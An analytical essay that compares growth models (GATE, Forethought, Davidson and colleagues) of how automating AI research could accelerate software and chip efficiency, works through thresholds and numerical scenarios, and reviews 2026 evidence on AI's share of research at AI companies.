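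Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion assumes that software efficiency can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude when AI becomes able to do all AI research. The low end of this range exceeds *GATE*'s four orders, even though *GATE*'s are measured from an earlier starting point.

Forethought's estimate has two parts. For the first, Forethought guesses that training such an AI will take 10^28 FLOP, four orders of magnitude more than the brain uses in 30 years, and gives a range of two to six orders of magnitude. The second adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than people do. The largest gain in the second part comes from overcoming the shortness of human life. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than the Chinchilla rule recommends for a network of that size. Correcting the imbalance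 might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000, better teaching material by a further 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's biological constraints by another 3 to 100.

With four smaller items included, the factors multiply to as much as 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought cuts this to 10 because some items may count the same gain twice. It also notes that the gains would be much larger than any on record. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a total of about 12 orders for software, but this isn't independent support because it uses the same range of 4 to 10 orders.

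Part of the disagreement with *GATE* may come from what each figure measures. Forethought's orders of magnitude describe how much more capable an AI could become with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers may be able to cut the compute needed for an existing capability by far fewer orders of magnitude, because below some amount an AI can't learn the task. *GATE* uses a single S for both.

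### How a limit slows progress

*GATE* multiplies the growth rate from the research equation by a braking factor:

braking factor = log(maximum ÷ current efficiency) / log(maximum ÷ initial efficiency)

The factor is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude remaining. If the maximum for software is 10^4, the factor is 1 at the start, 0.75 after a tenfold gain, 0.5 after a hundredfold gain and 0.25 after a thousandfold gain. A limit therefore slows progress from the first year, and efficiency never reaches the maximum.

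Forethought instead lowers r, the return to research, by a constant amount with each doubling of software efficiency, so r reaches zero at the limit. The two rules have a similar effect when cumulative research grows at a steady rate, because halving r then halves the growth rate of efficiency. There is no evidence for either rule. Forethought says that r could collapse much earlier, or stay near its present level until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit.

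### Ten years of constant research spending

Suppose global research spending stays constant for ten years from 2025. *GATE* starts hardware efficiency at 27.5% growth a year and software efficiency at 70%, both as continuous rates. Its fishing-out exponents, β in the research equation, are 0.0769 for hardware and 0.32 for software.

If ideas never got harder to find, growth would stay at these rates. Hardware efficiency would rise by a factor of e^2.75, or 15.6, and software efficiency by e^7, or about 1,100. With fishing-out, the research equation gives:

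efficiency after t years = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

Here g is the initial growth rate and initial efficiency is 1. For software, β × g × t is 0.32 × 0.70 × 10, or 2.24. Adding 1 and raising the result to the power 1/0.32 gives 39. For hardware, β × g × t is 0.21, and 1.21 to the power 1/0.0769 gives 12. No formula this simple works once a limit is added, so the last row of the table comes from a numerical calculation.

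| Gain after ten years | Hardware | Software | Both multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diminishing returns | 15.6 | 1,100 | 17,000 |
| Limit only | 11.5 | 135 | 1,600 |
| Fishing-out only | 12 | 39 | 480 |
| Fishing-out and limit | 9.5 | 24 | 230 |

The last column shows how much more effective compute a dollar spent on new chips buys.

Fishing-out reduces the ten-year software gain by a factor of 28 and the hardware gain by a factor of only 1.3. The growth rate after t years is g / (1 + β × g × t), so it halves when β × g × t reaches 1, which takes 4.5 years for software and 47 years for hardware. Software's β is about four times as large, so each doubling makes the next one harder by a larger percentage. Software also starts out growing 2.5 times as fast, so it gets through the easy doublings sooner. Together, these make software growth decay more than ten times as fast. After about nine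 years, both technologies are growing at 23% a year, and after that hardware grows faster.

The exact limits have little effect in the first decade. Software efficiency rises 13-fold if its maximum is 50, the lowest value *GATE* allows, and 31-fold if its maximum is 10^8. Hardware efficiency rises 8- to 10-fold across its whole range of maximum values. Changing software's β matters more. *GATE* takes the parallelization exponent λ from the study of Stockfish but not that study's β, which was 0.48. With the Stockfish β and no limit, software would improve 21-fold instead of 39-fold.

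### What a larger budget buys

*GATE* sets λ at 0.14 for both kinds of research when the input is dollars. Doubling a research budget therefore initially multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.14, or 1.10. The doubling costs an additional $100 billion a year for hardware and $5 billion a year for software.

| Effect of permanently doubling the research budget | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spending per year | $100 billion | $5 billion |
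| Initial growth rate | 27.5% → 30.3% | 70% → 77.1% |
| Efficiency after ten years, fishing-out only | 26% higher | 24% higher |
| Efficiency after ten years, with limits as well | 20% higher | 18% higher |
| Efficiency in the very long run, without limits | 3.5 times as high | 1.35 times as high |

At first, an extra dollar of software research adds about 50 times as much to growth as an extra dollar of hardware research. Software loses its lead in percentage terms within ten years, because the larger budget uses up the easy improvements sooner. But the extra software research costs $50 billion in total, compared with $1 trillion for hardware, and the software gain applies to all installed chips.

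But the software budget is almost certainly too low. *GATE* gets $5 billion by assuming 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, which leaves out the cost of compute. According to Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. If the true global budget were $50 billion, an extra dollar of software research would initially add only five times as much to growth as an extra dollar of hardware research. The ten-year efficiency gains would not change, because *GATE* adjusts the constant θ to give the same initial growth rate whatever the budget.

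The low λ has a larger effect on any scenario in which budgets rise. *GATE* converts from researchers to dollars by multiplying λ by 0.35. For software, this lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14 and r from the cited 1.25 to 0.44 (0.14/0.32), just as it lowers r for hardware from 5.2 to 1.8. Some conversion is reasonable for software because the cited figure relies mostly on counts of researchers and tests, but 0.35 is too low if about two thirds of an AI company's research budget goes to chips rather than salaries. If new spending on chips has its full effect and only the effect of spending on salaries is reduced by 65%, the multiplier becomes 0.78, λ is 0.31 and r is just under 1.

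With the default r of 0.44, research spending would have to grow fivefold every year to keep software growth at 70%. Starting from $5 billion, the budget would exceed world output in a little over six years. A return this low is hard to reconcile with the record of language models, whose software efficiency has grown about as fast as OpenAI's research input.

Anyone who wants to reproduce these results also has to choose between conflicting defaults. For software, *GATE*'s table gives a λ of 0.0625, which is outside the table's range of 0.14 to 1, while the text gives 0.14. The hardware table has a default of 0.14 and a range that starts at 0.0625, so the two numbers were probably swapped in the software table. The text also gives an initial software budget of $10 billion, but arrives at $5 billion two sentences later. *GATE*'s θ of 0.0307 matches only a λ of 0.14 and a budget of $5 billion.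 With the same θ and the table's λ, software growth would start at 12% a year instead of 70%. If θ were recalculated for a λ of 0.0625, the results for constant spending wouldn't change, but doubling the software budget would initially add only 3 percentage points to growth instead of 7.

### Starting from the growth rates of 2026

Recent estimates of growth are higher than *GATE*'s defaults. For chips, Epoch AI estimates growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), equivalent to a continuous rate of 40%. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips took over.

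Prices for using AI models support the common estimate that software efficiency triples each year, a continuous growth rate of 110%. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate that better algorithms contribute a factor of 3.2 a year. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is much higher, at tenfold a year.

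The next table applies these rates to the same ten years of constant spending, with *GATE*'s β and limits unchanged. It also includes a very low estimate from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which counts only software gains that don't depend on the size of the training run.

| Initial growth rate | No diminishing returns | Fishing-out only | Fishing-out and limit |
|---|---|---|---|
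| Hardware, 27.5% (*GATE*) | 15.6 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Hardware, 40% | 55 | 33 | 21 |
| Software, 9% (scale-independent gains) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Software, 70% (*GATE*) | 1,100 | 39 | 24 |
| Software, 110% (threefold a year) | 60,000 | 110 | 52 |
| Software, 230% (tenfold a year) | 10 billion | 760 | 200 |

With 40% for hardware and 110% for software, a dollar spent on new chips buys about 1,100 times as much effective compute after ten years, compared with 230 times under *GATE*'s defaults. At tenfold growth a year, the software limit removes almost three quarters of the gain that remains after fishing-out, compared with two fifths at *GATE*'s rate.

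Recent progress has been closer to the faster hardware scenario. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a chip from 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is a continuous growth rate of 40% a year over nine years. But research budgets were rising during that time, so progress would presumably have been slower had spending stayed constant.

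The right β to use with the faster software growth rates depends on what S measures. If researchers have simply become more productive, β can stay at 0.32 and only the initial growth rate needs to rise. But part of the difference between 70% and 110% may come from counting improvements that older estimates missed, such as better data. Suppose that, for the same research, the broader measure always grows 1.57 times as fast as the old one. Each doubling of the old measure then corresponds to 1.57 doublings of the new one, so β falls from 0.32 to 0.20. Without an upper limit, the ten-year gain is then about 320-fold, compared with 110-fold when β is 0.32, even though the initial growth rate is 110% in both cases. A modeller who updates the growth rate of software should therefore re-estimate β from the same data.

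## What happens when AI does the research

In the ten-year example, the equations took research budgets as given. Once AI systems do part of the research, the research input depends on effective compute, which depends on earlier research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, trace the idea to 1966, when the mathematician Irving J. Good suggested that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines. Researchers use the growth models to work out how much of the research AI has to do for progress to keep accelerating.

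### How effective compute feeds back on itself

In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI systems to do research. In the chip loop, AI systems design chips that give more computation per dollar, so a given budget runs more AI systems. In the economic loop, AI systems raise output by producing goods or doing research in fields such as medicine and materials, and companies spend part of the extra income on chips.

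A feedback loop can produce growth at a constant rate, as when money in a savings account earns interest on its interest. Forethought uses the human population as an example of a loop that accelerated. The population took about 660 years to double from 400 million, 140 years to double again, and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways of farming it, so each doubling of people more than doubled the food supply. The acceleration ended in the twentieth century, and any acceleration in AI would also end at some point.

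### The condition for two routes

Let f be the automation share, the fraction of research tasks in a sector that AI performs. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the research input is:

research input = (AI labour)^f × (human labour)^(1−f)

A doubling of AI labour then raises research input by a factor of 2^f, which is 1.15 when f is 0.2.

If companies use a constant share of their chips to run AI researchers, AI labour grows as fast as effective compute. Leaving aside the time it takes to replace old chips, that gives:

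g(AI labour) = g(S) + g(H) + g(spending on chips)

In the long run, each efficiency grows r times as fast as its research input. With human labour constant:

g(S) = rS × fS × g(AI labour)

g(H) = rH × fH × g(AI labour)

Adding the last two equations shows that 1% more AI labour eventually raises the two efficiencies by a combined k%, where:

k = fS × rS + fH × rH

That k% is itself an increase in AI labour, which brings another k²%, then k³%, and so on. If k is below 1, the original 1% and all the later increases add up to a finite total of 1/(1 − k)%. If k is above 1, each increase is larger than the one before, and growth is explosive.

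The estimated r for hardware, based on past chip research, is 5. With an automation share of 20%, doubling AI labour raises hardware research input by a factor of about 1.15. This makes chips about twice as good, since 1.15^5 is about 2, which doubles AI labour again. An automation share of 20% is therefore exactly the threshold for hardware at this r.

Automation also raises growth below the threshold, and the last few percentage points before the threshold add far more than the first few. Suppose human research labour and spending on chips both grow 5% a year, r is 1 for software and 5 for hardware, and AI does the same share f of both kinds of research. Combined hardware and software efficiency then grows at 30%/(1 − 6f) a year in the long run. That is 30% with no automation, 43% when AI does 5% of the research, 75% at 10% and 300% at 15%.

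### Adding output and general research

Davidson and colleagues extend the condition to the whole economy. In a simplified form it is:

fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA + fY > 1

Here fA is the automation share in general research, which covers all technology outside AI, and rA is the return to that research. fY is the automation share in producing goods and services. This term has no r because extra workers raise output directly, without new ideas. These two terms measure how much faster spending on chips grows when AI labour grows.

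The paper uses an r of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research, which gives these thresholds:

| What AI automates | Left-hand side of the condition | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | about 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Both | 6f | 17% |
| All sectors equally | about 7.3f | 13% |

The last threshold is 13.7% under the simplified formula. If rising output also pays for more ordinary machinery, the general-research term grows from 0.32 to about 0.48 (assuming a capital share of one third), and the threshold falls to 13.4%.

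Automating all general research and nothing else would contribute only 0.32, far too little for explosive growth. Automating all production would contribute 1, enough to reach the threshold without any research. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in a review that fully automated production, in which machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth on its own, while automated research would speed up the increase but might not cause it alone.

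A low threshold such as 13% refers to the share of all the work, weighted by importance, that AI performs with no human involvement that would limit its output. A company whose AI systems write 13% of its code therefore isn't necessarily about to set off an explosion. The formula also assumes that the remaining 87% never becomes a hard limit, however much AI labour there is.

### Why chips count for more but act later

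Hardware research counts five times as much as software research in the condition that determines whether growth eventually becomes explosive. The condition doesn't determine how soon that happens, and two sectors can meet it by the same margin yet take very different amounts of time to reach explosive growth.

Consider one route by itself, with λ at 1 and everything else constant. AI labour is then proportional to the efficiency A of that one technology. By the research equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(f − β), so it rises over time if f is larger than β. The time until growth becomes infinite is:

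time = 1 / ((f − β) × initial growth rate)

For hardware, β is 0.2 and growth starts at 37% a year. If AI does 25% of hardware research, f × r is 1.25, which is above the threshold, but growth takes 54 years to become infinite. For software with an r of 1.25, β is 0.8. With full automation, f × r is also 1.25, but growth starts at 110% a year and becomes infinite in 4.5 years.

Chips have a high r because their β is low. That lowers the threshold but doesn't make chips improve quickly, and their progress starts at a third of software's rate. Automating half of hardware research cuts the time to nine years, and automating all of it cuts the time to a little over three.

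The same difference appears if research effort in both fields jumps by the same factor and then stays constant. With r at 1 for software, software gains more at first, and hardware catches up once each field has done about 7.7 years' worth of research at today's pace. With ten times the effort, this would take nine months, but chips designed in that time would not yet be in data centres.

If software's r is clearly above 1, the software loop can speed up progress without more or better chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers full automation with λ larger than β by 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the last, and the growth rate is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. Starting from a growth rate of 110% a year, this tenfold increase would take about two years.

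### A singularity in six years

In their simulation, Davidson and colleagues let AI do all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector, with initial growth rates that match recent trends in AI. Growth becomes infinite within six years. Their values give:

1 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.32 + 0.05 = 1.32

Software contributes exactly 1, so the other sectors push the total above the threshold, and hardware accounts for 0.25 of the extra 0.32.

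If r is 1 and AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but also makes the next improvement twice as hard to find. These effects cancel, so better software doesn't change software's growth rate. Better chips raise that rate in proportion to their efficiency, because they add AI researchers without making software improvements harder to find.

A simplified version of the simulation shows the sequence. It includes only the two research sectors, sets λ to 1, and holds human labour and chip budgets constant.

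| Years after automation | Growth of software per year | Growth of hardware per year | Hardware efficiency (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110% | 37% | 1 |
| 2 | 230% | 39% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 550% | 49% | 5 |
| 6 | 2,300% | 120% | 21 |

The growth rates are continuous and become infinite after about seven years. The full simulation is faster because it also includes growing output, which pays for more chips. For the first three years, hardware improves at close to its old pace, and almost all the acceleration in software comes from chip progress that would have happened anyway. AI labour in hardware research becomes important only later, when there is an enormous amount of it.

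No real technology reaches infinity, so the equations must stop applying before the six years are up, and may do so much earlier. In the reduced version, software efficiency passes *GATE*'s default limit of 10,000 times its starting level before the end of the fourth year, when chips are less than five times as efficient as at the start.

The result also requires software's r to be close to 1. With the chess estimate of 0.83, the sum is 1.15 and growth is still explosive. With the OpenAI estimate of 0.32, which corrects for a fixed supply of chips for experiments, the sum is 0.64. For growth to be explosive, AI would then have to do about 11% of the work in other sectors instead of 5%, and the additional automation would probably be in places where AI is harder to introduce than in a software company. The 0.32 estimate is somewhat too low for this purpose, because chips improve in the simulation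 and researchers could run more experiments on them.

### Estimates from the other models

In the Full Takeoff Model, the share of tasks that AI automates grows with the effective compute in the largest training run, and research speeds up gradually. Davidson ran the model with and without automation. In the best-guess scenario, the transition from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with automation, which is about 2.5 times as fast. The transition spans four orders of magnitude of effective compute, so automation raises average growth from 0.33 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year.

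That is a much milder effect than a singularity, mainly because it is an average over a period when AI mostly does only part of the work, but also because the model includes equipment that AI can't replace. Davidson expects much faster progress afterwards. He thinks it would take less than a year to get from AGI to superintelligence (AI that is far better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks), because AGI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold.

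When Davidson draws the inputs at random, the transition takes no more than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median is 2.9 years for the whole economy and 4.3 years for research tasks in software and hardware. In many runs, AI can already do most research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy. The transition in research therefore starts much earlier, and its longer median doesn't mean that research is harder to automate.

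In March 2025, Forethought estimated how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI has fully automated the work, setting aside regulation and other deliberate limits.

| Loop | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|
| Software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% |
| Chip production | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology together | about 75% |
| All three together | about 90% |

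Chip production gets the highest figure because it relies least on new ideas. If robots can build chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots pushes r above 1. Scarce raw materials could pull r below 1, but Forethought notes that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. This loop would be the hardest to start because it requires robots that can do all the physical work.

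Forethought adds the r values of the loops, as the condition above does with full automation. Its probabilities for combinations of loops are still lower than they would be if the loops were independent. If software and chip technology were independent, the chance that at least one is enough on its own would be 82.5%, even before adding their r values. Forethought gives 75% because both loops could fail for the same reason. For example, extra intelligence may not help much with any kind of research.

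A later model from Forethought covers only the software loop, with computing power held constant. It separates the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research from any acceleration afterwards. Forethought guesses that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and gives a 60% chance that it would then accelerate. It also puts the chance of more than three years of AI progress in a single year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%. Because of the initial speed-up, someone who is confident that software alone can't produce a singularity could still expect a very disruptive year or two.

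### Tasks that AI can't do

The thresholds assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so unlimited AI labour on 20% of the tasks could in principle raise research input without limit. That is hard to believe, because if AI wrote code instantly but people still had to choose every project, research would go only as fast as people could choose.

The Full Takeoff Model uses a lower elasticity of about 0.67. When AI automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, which raises the total multiplier to at most 1/(1 − x)³ at this elasticity.

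| Share of tasks automated | Gain from moving people to other tasks | Maximum gain with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1 million times |

With a maximum like this, no fixed automation share below 100% can sustain an explosion. At a share of 20%, the speed of research at most doubles, and progress slows again as ideas keep getting harder to find. The low thresholds in the network model therefore depend heavily on its elasticity.

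Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The formula in the table gives an idea of how fast. When AI labour is abundant, research input grows three times as fast as the remaining human share shrinks, in logarithmic terms. With an r of 1, keeping software growth at 110% a year requires research input to grow by 110% a year, so the human share has to shrink by about 31% a year. If it started at 50% of tasks, it would have to fall to 35% after one year and below 6% after six. For software growth to accelerate, the human share must shrink by a larger percentage each year.

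This could happen, because the same effective compute that supplies AI labour also makes AI more capable. In the Full Takeoff Model, automation speeds up whenever effective compute grows faster. The weak point is the assumption that enough effective compute can automate every task. If people have to keep making a few decisions, perhaps because a company or a government insists on it, the human share stops falling and the research input reaches its maximum.

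It also matters which tasks remain for humans. The formula treats them all alike, but a company could let AI choose among a thousand cheap experiments and require human approval only for the few expensive ones. A small human share might then delay research very little. Cunningham and colleagues don't settle the question either. They leave four topics to later work: judgement about research directions; the decision to automate; the separate treatment of software, hardware and data; and empirical estimation of the condition with economic feedback.

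### Factories, and returns from an earlier era

In the network model, a better chip design raises AI labour with no delay for production and installation. Adding a constant delay makes each round of improvement take longer but does not change the threshold, because each round still leads to a larger one.

In the six-year simulation, a delay also removes the singularity. Software growth there speeds up only when AI labour gets more or better chips. If every new design takes two years to reach data centres, today's software growth depends on chips designed two years ago, which have a finite efficiency. Growth can still become enormous, but it can't become infinite at a finite date. Only a software loop with an r above 1 could make that happen without new chips.

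The delay might not slow the early years much. In the reduced version, chips improve at nearly their old rate for about three years, and companies have already designed many of the chips they will install in that time. The delay matters more once AI makes hardware research much faster, because factories may not be able to keep up with the new designs. Robots could shorten construction times, but most estimates of chip returns don't account for this.

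The r of 5 for hardware also comes from a period when engineers could still make easy gains, such as by lowering numerical precision. Forethought first lowers r to 3 because it assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of hardware research inputs and equipment makes up the rest. It then doubles r to 6 because better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI, and reduces it to about 4 because easy ideas are running out. It allows for a further reduction because experts see limits to present chip technology, but still expects r to be comfortably above 1.

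The doubling in the middle is the least secure step. Without it, and before any allowance for easy ideas running out, r is 3. *GATE*'s default settings imply 1.8. The effect on the thresholds is large:

| r for hardware | Share needed, hardware research only | Share needed, both kinds of research | Sum in the six-year simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 17% | 1.32 |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 1.22 |
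| 1.8 | 56% | 36% | 1.16 |

The six-year scenario stays above the threshold in every row because it depends mostly on software. A low hardware return is therefore a weak objection to an explosion after AI has taken over all of software research, and doubts about software's own r are a stronger one. A low hardware return is a better objection to the claim that automating a little chip research would be enough to cause an explosion.

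### How much of the research AI does in 2026

AI now does a substantial part of the work at leading AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers.

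OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning AI that completes clearly specified research jobs for a human supervisor, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. But high-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote. Somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck, and thinks computing power may also become more important. The simplest version of the condition leaves out both of these limits.

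Agent hours and lines of code don't translate directly into an automation share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, an outside evaluator whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses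 that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, which are the tasks AI does best.

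Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour, because AI assistance doesn't supply more chips. Suppose software normally accounts for half of progress, and the half from computing power continues at its old pace. Software then has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour has a weight of one third in software research and the elasticity between labour and compute is 1, that takes 27 times as much research labour.

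OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller speed-up. If a day of agent work is worth a day of human work, adding 3.1 agent-workdays to every human workday gives 4.1 times the labour. With the same weights, software progress would be 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast. METR says it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3. The two companies may differ, and an agent may be worth much more than a person on some tasks and nothing on others. But if the true speed-up is close to 2, labour probably matters more in AI research than company spending suggests.

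None of this shows yet that the loop sustains itself. Giving a research team many more assistants speeds up its work once, whatever the value of r. Evidence for an r above 1 would be progress that keeps accelerating after the research is automated, without help from a growing supply of chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound, and one doubling isn't enough to tell whether the next will come sooner.

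These measurements all cover AI companies' own research, which is mostly software. They leave out the engineers who design chips and manufacturing equipment at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so they don't show how close hardware research is to an automation share of 20%. A chip company could easily repeat OpenAI's count of agent hours, but it would be more useful to measure the share of design and process research that no longer has to wait for a person.
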